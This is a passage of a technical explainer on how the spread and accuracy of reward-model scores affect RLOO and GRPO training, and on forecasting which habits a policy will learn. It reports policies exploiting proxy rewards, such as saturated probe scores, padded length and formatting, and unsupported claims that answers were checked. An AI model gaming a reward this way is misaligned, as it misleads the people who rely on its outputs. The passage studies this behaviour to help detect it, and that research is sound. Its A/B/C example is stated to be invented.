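To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward. The starting policy was a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, and varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from the starting policy's answers. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from other models. A sixth reward model ranked answers in the same order as ArmoRM, but its scores were closer together. The researchers put all scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$.

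| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores pushed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

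They then trained the policy with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts for six epochs (passes through the prompts), three times with each reward. The gold reward rose more slowly with the compressed version of ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. For roughly the first two epochs, one of the trained reward models improved the gold reward faster than ArmoRM itself. It lost this advantage with longer training, where the gold reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy.

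After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate model whose scores barely varied.

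Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers rise together, so we can't tell from these five which of the two matters. The evidence for a separate effect of variance comes mainly from the compressed version of ArmoRM. The five do support testing on the policy's own answers, which are the ones that count in training. The reward model trained only on the policy's pairs is the most accurate of the five on those answers, but a test on UltraFeedback answers would rank it last.

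A second experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores of 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every policy, so a team choosing by variance alone would have picked it. It produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in gold reward.

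### What changes under GRPO

A small spread in a group's scores means small updates under RLOO, but not under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98 have a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the GRPO advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1 give the same GRPO advantages. Under RLOO, the advantages are ±0.0067 in the first group and ±0.67 in the second.

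A tiny spread therefore does not slow down GRPO. It makes the update depend on whatever produced the tiny difference. Suppose that the scores in a group vary for two unrelated reasons: real differences in quality, with standard deviation $s_q$, and noise, with standard deviation $s_e$. The share of the variation in the advantages that comes from noise is

$$\frac{s_e^2}{s_q^2 + s_e^2}.$$

With $s_e = 0.005$, noise makes up 0.2% of the variation if $s_q$ is 0.1, 50% if $s_q$ is 0.005, and 96% if $s_q$ is 0.001. These shares are the same under GRPO and RLOO, but the two methods weight the groups differently. GRPO gives every group whose scores are not all tied advantages of the same typical size. Under RLOO, groups with nearly equal scores produce small updates, so groups with real differences contribute most of the batch's update.

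The noise can also be systematic. If a reward model adds 0.01 points for headings, the bonus hardly matters in a group whose scores range from 0.2 to 0.9. But in a group where all answers would otherwise score 0.97, GRPO reinforces whichever answers have headings. A small systematic error can do the most damage on prompts where the answers would otherwise score the same.

Multiplying all scores by a constant has a similar drawback under RLOO. Razin and colleagues warn that when the score variance is low, noise may dominate the gradient estimates, and scaling up the scores amplifies that noise. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends. They also ran GRPO with several policies and public reward models, but they used RLOO for the controlled comparison of different score spreads.

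Under GRPO, a group gives no signal only when all its scores are exactly equal. The formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *SCOPE-RL*. Some versions add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation before dividing, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) do in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the group with scores of 0.97 and 0.98 keeps 98% of its advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it keeps a third, while a group with a standard deviation of 0.2 still keeps 95%. A team that has to use a reward model that gives many groups nearly equal scores can therefore use a larger constant to reduce those groups' influence.

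### Three measurements on stored rollouts

The share of tied pairs is the fraction of rollout pairs from the same group that get equal scores. The share of groups without signal is the fraction of groups in which all rollouts get the same score. These shares can differ widely. If seven of a group's eight rollouts score 1 and the other scores 0, 75% of the pairs are tied, but the group still provides a signal.

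The share of variance within prompts compares the spread that training uses with the total spread of the scores:

$$W = \frac{\text{average variance within prompts}}{\text{variance of all scores}}.$$

$W$ does not change if a reward model multiplies all its scores by a constant, so it allows a fair comparison between a candidate that scores from 0 to 1 and one that scores from −20 to 20. For the easy and the hard prompt in the example of pooled accuracy, $W$ is only 4%, because nearly all the variation is between the two prompts. A high $W$ does not prove that a reward model is good, since random numbers would have a $W$ close to 100%.

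$W$ also depends on the group size. For one reward on medical prompts, Yazdani and colleagues measured a $W$ of 9.2% with groups of two, 15.7% with groups of eight and 17.3% with groups of 32, all from the same pool of rollouts. With groups of size $n$, the measured variance within prompts is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, which accounts for almost all of the increase. A team should compare candidates at the same group size, or multiply each $W$ by $n/(n-1)$.

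With a binary reward, the share of groups without signal follows from the policy's success rate. If each answer to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, a group of $n$ answers gives no signal with probability

$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups of 4 without signal | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
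| 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

The values for 10%, 5% and 1% are the same as those for 90%, 95% and 99%. The average success rate over a training set is not enough for this calculation. If the policy solves half of the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is 50%, but 43% of groups of eight give no signal.

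A team with 16 stored rollouts per prompt can estimate the figure for groups of eight by drawing eight of the 16 without replacement. If 15 of the 16 are correct, half of the possible groups contain only correct answers. If 14 are correct, 23% do.

The reward model is at fault for a group without signal only if the answers in it differ in quality. Even an exact verifier gives no signal on a prompt that the policy always solves, because every answer is correct. The team should therefore also count ties among pairs with different reference labels. Many ties among these pairs mean that the reward model misses real differences. If most ties are instead between equally good answers, the prompts are too easy or too hard for the policy.

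Some ties come from rounding in the code. Many reward models turn a raw output into a probability with the logistic function, which flattens near 1. Raw outputs of 7 and 9 become 0.9991 and 0.9999, and both round to exactly 1 if the code stores them in the 16-bit bfloat16 format. Storing scores in 32 bits avoids this.

If a judge's verdicts vary between calls, the team should also check whether the score differences are repeatable. Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each criterion and counted the pairs of answers whose scores stayed different and in the same order. A reward model that always gives the same answer the same score passes this check automatically, so the team can instead compare its accuracy in groups with a small score spread to its accuracy in the other groups. If accuracy is close to 50% in the small-spread groups, the small differences are useless.

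### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

Xie and colleagues trained policies with five judges that differed in size and method. Four were probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. These probes estimate the probability that an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities. The fifth judge, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its verdicts.

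Each judge supplied the reward for one GRPO run, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science prompts with four rollouts per prompt. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded the policies' answers to 100 other prompts. The starting policy scored 0.232.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
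| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The 8B probe agreed best with the reference labels on fixed answers, but training with it produced the weakest policy. The gap of 0.137 between that policy and the 1.7B probe's is larger than the choice of 100 evaluation prompts would explain, though that choice could explain most of the other gaps. Xie and colleagues trained only one policy with each judge, so the intervals leave out variation between random seeds. The first column may not describe the exact judges used in training, because they fitted the probes for the fixed-answer test on 1,000 questions and separately fitted the probe for training on 450 responses.

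They looked for an explanation in the rewards at step 800, using eight groups of four rollouts for each of three judges.

| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within groups | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.911 | 0.032 | 1 of 8 |
| 8B probe | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 8 of 8 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.706 | 0.102 | 1 of 8 |

The 8B probe's rewards were saturated, with nearly every answer receiving the maximum. Xie and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the weaker policy, because it leaves GRPO little variation to learn from. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards even when it is as small as 0.0005, so the updates more likely followed meaningless differences than became too small, unless the code used a large $\varepsilon$.

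Overoptimization could also explain the saturation, because a policy that has learned to exploit a faulty judge will get nearly perfect rewards. The rollouts came from the end of the compared period, when the policy had already trained on the probe's scores for 800 steps. In one answer, the policy trained with the 8B probe repeated the label that introduces an assistant's reply, and GPT-4o gave that answer a score of zero. Scoring rollouts from the starting policy would help tell the two explanations apart, because training cannot have caused saturation that was already present at the start.

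More spread did not mean a better policy here either. The written verdicts had three times the within-group spread of the 1.7B probe, but the policy trained on them scored 0.594, while the policy trained on the probe scored 0.643. That difference could be due to chance.

### Whether more signal leads to a better policy

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, screened a reward on stored rollouts and then ran the training. They wanted a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to stop thinking sooner without losing accuracy, so they considered rewards that favour short correct answers. The stored rollouts were eight attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones.

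With one length limit for all problems, about 52% of the groups gave no training signal. When the researchers instead set each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers, that share fell to about 1%. Shorter correct answers also tended to get higher advantages, as intended, with a correlation of −0.60 between advantage and length. A team with these figures would clearly have chosen separate limits.

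The training runs did not support this. The table shows results on AMC, a set of competition problems. The token counts cover only the model's reasoning.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Average tokens | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.3% | 6,280 | |
| Same length penalty for all problems | 80.3% | 5,911 | −5.9% |
| Separate limits, best run | 83.0% | 5,996 | −4.5% |
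| Separate limits, full training set | 79.2% | 6,264 | −0.3% |

In training, the simple penalty shortened the reasoning more than any version with separate limits. Its lead over the best of them is small and may be chance, but the large advantage that separate limits had in the offline check had disappeared. Training was not an exact test of the offline result, because its separate limits began at the median length of each problem's correct answers and then tightened towards the point where the model could already answer correctly. Jayabahu and Adeleke had cautioned that a signal in stored data does not guarantee that training will follow it.

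A model may not be able to learn where it should have stopped from a single reward for a 5,000-token trace. The simple penalty mostly removed some of the longest traces, and the median answer became 7.7% longer. The share of groups with signal shows whether an update will happen, but not whether the policy can find the behaviour the team wants.

Yazdani and colleagues compared two ways of turning the same verdicts into a reward. The usual method adds up points, so two answers that meet different criteria can tie. Their alternative uses item response theory, from educational testing, which treats each criterion like an exam question with its own difficulty and its own power to separate strong answers from weak ones. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the answer's full pattern of passes and failures. They calculated both rewards for the same rollouts, in groups of eight.

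| Measure | Added points | Item response reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs, medical prompts | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Tied pairs, science prompts | 20.6% | 19.1% |
| Variance within prompts, medical | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| Variance within prompts, science | 17.6% | 24.1% |

The new reward produced fewer ties in all 12 combinations of three policies and four datasets, by between 2% and 58%. The share of variance within prompts was 1.2 to 2.2 times as high. After GRPO training, however, only Qwen3.5-4B improved noticeably. Averaged over the datasets, it met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than when trained with added points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 0.1 points and Qwen3.5-2B lost 0.2. Each condition had only one training run, so even the 1.7-point gain is uncertain. The new reward also changes the order of some answers, so the gain may not come from breaking ties.

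Liu and colleagues report the most favourable result. When fewer than half of the eight attempts at a mathematics problem were correct, they broke the problem into sub-questions with known answers and gave partial rewards for progress through them. More groups of attempts then had unequal rewards, and the average score on four test sets was 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO that rewarded only the final answer. Using sub-questions for every problem gave only 58.5%. The sub-questions also guided the policy during training, so the gain is not due to reward spread alone.

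These studies support using the spread of scores to find faults in a reward model, but not to rank reward models that have no obvious fault. A wider spread helps only if it reflects differences in quality that the policy can learn from.

### The spread of the three candidates' scores

In the example, whose setup and results are invented, the team plans to use GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. It calculates the spread of scores on the 120 mathematics and code prompts that have both correct and wrong answers, so if the scores don't differ there, the candidate reward model is at fault.

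| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within prompts | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Share of variance within prompts | 18% | 41% | 47% |
| Tied pairs | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Groups of eight without signal | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Prompts with a standard deviation below 0.01 | 30 | 4 | 2 |

Candidate B has ties because it gives scores in steps of 0.1. The ties waste about one group in 20, a small loss of computing time. Candidate A never ties, but on 30 prompts its scores are almost equal. Its within-prompt accuracy is 51% on those prompts and 71% on the other 90. GRPO would give both sets of prompts equally large advantages, so A would push the policy in a nearly random direction on those 30 prompts, a quarter of the total. With RLOO, the same 30 prompts would have almost no effect.

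Candidate C's scores have the largest spread, but part of it comes from a bonus for answers that claim to have been checked, so the extra spread counts against C. The team still ranks B first and stores its scores using raw probabilities instead of rounded steps, which may remove the ties without changing the judge.

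## Forecasting what the policy will learn from the scores

Within-prompt accuracy and reward spread summarize a candidate's scores, but they don't show which habits the policy will learn from those scores, such as writing longer answers or adding more headers. Wang and colleagues forecast such changes before training, using stored rollouts and the scores of two reward models. They designed the method for teams that are about to edit or replace a reward model. It can also compare candidates for a new run, because it forecasts how policies trained with the two reward models will differ.

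### The forecast

Let $f(y)$ be a feature that a program can count in an answer $y$, such as the number of headers, and let

$$\Delta r(y) = r_{\text{new}}(y) - r_{\text{old}}(y)$$

be the difference between the scores that the two reward models give to that answer. For a prompt $x$ with $n$ rollouts, the within-prompt covariance of the two is

$$\text{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-\bar f)(\Delta r_i-\overline{\Delta r}).$$

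It is positive if answers with more headers tend to gain more from the change of reward model. The forecast is

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x[\text{Cov}_x(f,\Delta r)],$$

where $\Delta s$ is how much more of the feature the policy will produce with the new reward model than with the old one. The coefficient $\kappa$ depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

Suppose four rollouts of a prompt have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headers, with score differences of −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The mean number of headers is 3 and the mean score difference is 0, so the products of the deviations from these means are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, and their average, the covariance, is 0.05. Wang and colleagues fitted a coefficient of about 47 for headers and bold text after 200 steps of RLOO. If this prompt is typical, the policy will write about 47 × 0.05 = 2.35 more headers per answer than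 it would have with the old reward model.

The coefficient of 47 applies only to their model, reward scale, learning rate and number of steps. A team that has changed a reward model before can fit its own coefficient by dividing the change it observed in a feature by the covariance. Without a coefficient, a team can still forecast the direction in which a feature will change and which of several reward models will change it most.

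### Why the covariance matters

The formula follows from a simplified training step that multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\eta A(y)}$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The new average of the feature is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f e^{\eta A}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta A}]}.$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta A}$ is close to $1+\eta A$. Substituting this and dropping terms in $\eta^2$ gives

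$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\left(\mathbb{E}[fA] - \mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[A]\right) = \eta\,\text{Cov}(f,A).$$

In the example, with the score difference as the advantage and $\eta = 1$, the average number of headers rises from 3 to 3.05 by exact calculation, which is consistent with the covariance of 0.05.

RLOO's advantage is the score minus a baseline that does not depend on the answer, so the baseline does not affect the covariance. One step therefore changes the feature by $\eta\,\text{Cov}(f,r_{\text{old}})$ with the old reward model and by $\eta\,\text{Cov}(f,r_{\text{new}})$ with the new one. The difference is $\eta\,\text{Cov}(f,\Delta r)$. If the covariance stayed the same for $T$ steps, $\kappa$ would be $\eta T$.

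A second derivation starts from the end of training, with the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. This policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. To first order, the same formula follows, with $\kappa = 1/\beta$. Wang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.005, so $\kappa$ would be 200. Their fitted coefficients after 200 steps were 47 for headers and bold text, 41 for list markers and 49 for length, so the policy had made only about a quarter of the change predicted for the end of training.

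They also raised the scores for headers and lists and trained with three different KL penalties. The early response was about the same for all three, as the one-step derivation implies. It then levelled off, which the derivation does not predict, with 63% of the total change completed within 17 to 42 steps. A team that doubles the length of its run should therefore not double the coefficient.

Real training does not fully meet the assumptions of either derivation. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives a similar formula for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different answers. In this formula, the change in entropy depends on the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the single-token version in five training settings and found only weak correlations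 between the predicted and observed changes. The paper suggests that this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The covariance forecast is easier than predicting every step because it compares two runs with the same starting point, random seed and prompt order, so much of the noise probably cancels.

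GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, so the forecast has to do the same:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Cov}_x\left(f,\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{new}}}\right) - \text{Cov}_x\left(f,\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{old}}}\right)\right],$$

where $s_{\text{new}}$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ are the standard deviations of each reward model's scores for the prompt. Suppose the old scores for the four rollouts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the new reward model simply doubles them. The covariance of headers with the score difference is 0.25, and under RLOO the policy will add headers faster. Under GRPO, the two terms are equal and the forecast is zero.

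### Pricing a feature by deleting it

A more obvious way to find out what a reward model rewards is to delete a feature from an answer and score the answer again. Wang and colleagues call the average drop in score the feature's price:

$$p = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y^{-f})\right],$$

where $y^{-f}$ is the same answer without the feature.

Deleting a feature separates its effect from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. *RATE* (2024) does this by using a language model to rewrite answers with one attribute changed. It compares each rewrite with a second rewrite that restores the attribute, so that side effects of rewriting largely cancel. Across a variety of reward models, these estimates differed substantially from those obtained by simply comparing answers with and without the attribute.

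Training, however, does not separate these effects. It makes whole answers more or less probable, so headers become more common if they tend to occur in high-scoring answers, even when something else raised the scores. The policy's incentive to use headers is therefore described by the covariance between headers and score. The change in score when headers are deleted shows only how the reward model responds to the headers themselves.

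To forecast a change from prices, Wang and colleagues multiply the change in each feature's price per unit by the covariance between features:

$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa \sum_j \text{Cov}(f_k,f_j)\,\Delta p_j.$$

In the example, the variance of the header counts is 5. If the new reward model gives 0.01 more for every header, the result is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, the same as before. Now suppose the four answers are also 300, 400, 500 and 600 tokens long, and half of the extra score is for length. A team that deletes the headers will find that the new model gives only 0.005 more per header, so the forecast falls by half. The covariance of length with the score difference is 2.5 tokens, and multiplying it by the coefficient of 49 gives a forecast of about 122 more tokens per answer. A forecast based only on the extra score for length itself would be about 61. The team cannot correct this by measuring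 that extra score separately, because no rewrite can shorten an answer and leave everything else unchanged.

The effects of individual features on the reward also can't simply be added together when a reward model does not score those features independently. On 18,537 answers, deleting headers and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.174 standard deviations on average, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, or 2.4 times the sum. An answer that retained either kind of formatting kept most of its score, so adding a header to a heavily formatted answer raises the reward by less than the average per header.

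### The experiment

The policies and the original reward model come from *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open language model, on conversations and then trained it with RLOO. The proxy reward came from a reward model built on the same base model and trained on 3,000 pairs of answers. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models, which had also labeled those pairs.

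Wang and colleagues retrained this proxy nine times with the same data in the same order, changing only the labels. Some training pairs consisted of an answer and a copy without one feature. By shifting the labels of these pairs, they could raise or lower the score for headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. Eight of the reward models combined these changes in different ways. The ninth had no shifted labels and served as a placebo, since retraining alone might change a policy's behaviour.

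The researchers took six policies already trained for 600 steps on the original proxy and trained each for another 50 steps on the placebo. They then branched each policy into nine runs of 200 steps, one per reward model, for 54 runs in total. They computed every forecast from stored rollouts and fixed their analysis plan before the first run. Finally, they measured each run's difference from the placebo run that started from the same policy.

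Answer length grew out of control in the runs with two of the eight edited reward models, and by step 200 about 48% and 30% of the answers reached the length limit. The researchers excluded these two from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. That left 24 forecasts of direction, one for each of the four formatting features under each of the six remaining reward models. Twenty had the same sign for all six starting policies, and all 20 were correct at the end of training.

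That result does not favour covariance over deletion prices, which also got all 20 directions right. Most of these forecasts are also fairly easy, because the researchers had deliberately changed the scores for the same features. The size of the changes is a harder test. The researchers measured it with the explained share,

$$1 - \frac{\sum(\text{observed change} - \text{forecast})^2}{\sum(\text{observed change})^2},$$

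which is 100% for a perfect forecast and 0% for a forecast of no change. For headers and bold text, list markers and length together, the covariance forecast explained 82% (95% interval 80% to 88%), and deletion prices explained 50% (46% to 53%). Both figures use one coefficient per feature, fitted to the results. With all eight edited reward models, the figures were 83% and 15%.

The table shows averages over the six starting policies at steps 160 to 200, in units of the feature's standard deviation within a prompt. A plus or minus in the first column shows whether the edit raised or lowered the score for a feature. Headers include bold text.

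| Edit to the reward model | Headers: observed | Headers: covariance | Headers: prices | Length: observed | Length: covariance | Length: prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers −, lists −, summaries − | −1.45 | −0.54 | −1.13 | 1.28 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| Headers −, lists +, summaries −, resources + | −1.72 | −0.82 | −1.25 | 1.54 | 1.17 | −0.19 |
| Headers +, lists −, summaries −, resources + | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
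| Headers +, lists −, summaries + | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Headers +, lists +, summaries − | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 2.01 | 1.67 | 0.46 |
| All four + | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

All six edits made answers longer, even the one that lowered the scores for headers, lists and summaries. The covariance forecast explained 84% of the change in length. Deletion tests, which measure how the score changes when a feature is removed, explained 7% and had the wrong sign for two edits. For headers, deletion tests explained 87% of the change and the covariance forecast explained 71%. A team that only cares about a feature it can delete cleanly may therefore do just as well with deletion tests, but most teams also care about length.

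The researchers repeated the runs under GRPO with three of the starting policies. All 22 consistent forecasts of direction were correct, and the covariance forecast explained 75% of the size of the changes, compared with 55% for deletion prices. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation, as the GRPO formula requires, raised the explained share only from 86% to 90% early in training and made no difference at step 200.

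### Replacing the reward model

Most teams that change a reward model replace it with a better one instead of shifting a few labels. Wang and colleagues tested this case with three replacements from the earlier paper. Two were Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, and the third was a Llama model trained on 20,000. They kept the coefficients from the first experiment, so they also tested whether a coefficient from one edit works for another.

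With three starting policies, the forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the size of the changes. It explained 74% once the researchers added the other three policies. When they refitted the coefficients to the first three policies' runs, covariance explained 77% and deletion-based estimates explained 30%. As forecast, all three replacements led to more formatting and longer answers. The largest error was with the Llama model, where the policy added about three times as many headers as predicted, although the predicted number was small.

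These replacements are still more alike than the candidates on a typical short list, because they trained on pairs from the same pool, labeled by the same gold reward that labeled the original proxy's data. Nobody has tested whether the forecast works equally well for reward models from different developers with different ideas of a good answer.

### Forecasting the gap between proxy and gold reward

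A forecast of length or formatting does not show whether answers will get better. For that, the researchers apply the same formula to what they call rent,

$$\rho(x,y) = z_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - z_{\text{gold}}(x,y),$$

where $z$ is a score rescaled so that both rewards use the same units. Rent, a measure introduced in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, is high for an answer that the proxy overrates. At the branching point, average rent was already about 0.7 standard deviations. The gold reward is itself only the output of two reward models, but the earlier paper checked it with two Gemma 4 judges, which agreed with it on about 86% of 444 pairs.

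When the feature is rent, the covariance is positive if the new reward model raises the scores of answers that the original proxy already overrates. In that case, training should increase rent. The researchers measured rent with the original proxy in every run, including those that trained on a different reward model. The KL column shows how much further the policy had moved from the branching point than the placebo policy had by the end of the run.

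| Edit to the reward model | Forecast covariance for rent | Change in rent, steps 20–30 | Change in rent, steps 160–200 | Extra KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers +, lists −, summaries + | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 | −0.001 |
| Headers +, lists −, summaries −, resources + | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.008 |
| All four + | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Headers +, lists +, summaries − | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 | 0.045 |
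| Headers −, lists −, summaries − | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 | 0.069 |
| Headers −, lists +, summaries −, resources + | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 | 0.091 |

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. A random ordering of six items has a 1 in 120 chance of reaching 0.94 or higher. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit with the best forecast had the best result early on and the worst at the end.

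A short trial run would not have caught this, because the ranking by observed rent also reversed between the early and late steps. Proxy reward, measured with the original proxy, moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations, so nearly all of the extra rent in the late steps was lost gold reward, up to 0.22 standard deviations with the worst edit.

The reversal occurred for all six starting policies. It occurred again when the researchers gave all the reward models the same initial reward spread (1.00 early, −0.60 late) and when they used GRPO (0.89 early, −0.83 late). But these repetitions used the same six kinds of edit and some of the same starting policies, so they are not independent evidence that other edits would behave this way.

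The three real replacements ranked in the predicted order. As forecast, rent fell and gold reward rose with all three. Rent fell most with the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs, by 0.10 standard deviations early and 0.38 at step 200, and least with the Llama model, by 0.07 and 0.14. Three items fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence, because the forecasts for both rent and gold reward were correct in all 18 combinations of replacement and starting policy.

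Wang and colleagues also applied the forecast to 13 changes to the reward from the earlier paper, such as length penalties and occasional checks with the gold reward. These runs began from the fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning. The forecast's correlation with the observed change in rent was 0.91 at step 50 and 0.99 at step 150, but the researchers calculated the forecast when they already knew the outcomes. For gold reward, the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.51. Rent can fall because the proxy reward falls, even if the answers don't improve, so a team should also forecast gold reward directly.

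### Why the ranking may reverse

The researchers' explanation is exploratory because they looked for it after seeing the reversal. By the end of training, rent had risen most with the edits that moved the policy furthest from the branching point. The correlation between extra KL divergence and the change in rent was 0.89 in the first batch and 0.77 in each of the two repetitions.

The policy moved furthest with the two edits that lowered the score for headers. At first it removed headers at about the forecast rate, but by step 200 it had removed two to three times as many as forecast. The five measured features (the four kinds of formatting and length) do not account for the loss of quality. If each feature had kept its initial effect on rent, the changes in these features would have lowered average rent by 0.011 standard deviations, but average rent rose by 0.118. The researchers do not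 know what else about the answers got worse.

They tested part of this explanation in 27 new runs, with the hypotheses fixed beforehand. One reward model raised the score for formatting and another lowered it by the same amount. The policy again moved further with the model that lowered the score, for every starting policy and KL penalty, but gold reward did not consistently fall as distance increased. Distance is therefore at most a warning sign, and the experiment does not establish that it causes the loss of gold reward.

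A more direct reason forecasts become inaccurate may be that the incentives change during training. The researchers used stored rollouts from the end of these runs to recalculate the covariance at step 400 with the policy's new answers. With a KL penalty of 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a penalty of 0.005, it had changed sign, and the same reward model now favoured formatting compared with the placebo. The researchers cannot explain the change of sign.

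All of this evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy, one set of prompts and reward models of a similar size. The study used nearly 3,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why no larger test exists. The main forecasts also concern policies that had already trained on the original proxy for hundreds of steps and used about 16 headers and bold spans per answer. A drop in the score for headers may do less harm to a policy that rarely uses them.

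### Running the forecast on the three candidates

The team in the invented example has already scored its 3,200 stored rollouts with A, B and C, so it can make the forecast as follows without further model calls.

1. Put the scores on the scale that training will use. The team plans to use GRPO, so it divides each candidate's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt, with the same $\varepsilon$ as in the training code.
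2. Choose the features. Length belongs on every list. The team adds headers and the sentence claiming that the result has been checked, which it found while reading C's errors.
3. For each prompt, calculate the covariance of every feature with every candidate's scores, then average over prompts.
4. Do the same with the reference labels as the feature, to forecast quality.
5. Subtract one candidate's averages from another's. Bootstrap over prompts, and ignore any difference whose interval includes zero.
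6. If an earlier change of reward model in the same training setup gives a coefficient, use it to forecast sizes. Otherwise use only the signs and the order.

Step 4 combines the measures from the earlier tests. Under GRPO, the covariance between the labels and the rescaled scores is their within-prompt correlation times the standard deviation of the labels. Under RLOO, the product also includes the reward spread.

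The values below are invented, like the rest of the example. The first row covers the 120 mathematics and code prompts that have both correct and wrong answers.

| Covariance with the rescaled scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Length in tokens | 36 | 6 | 12 |
| Number of headers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claims to have been checked | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

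The forecast for correctness is higher with B than with A, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. B and C are too close to separate on that row, but they differ clearly on the last row. The value for C there means that the 15% of answers that contain the sentence score on average 0.6 standard deviations above the other rollouts for the same prompt, with each group's mean as the baseline. Training with C should therefore make the sentence more common than training with B would.

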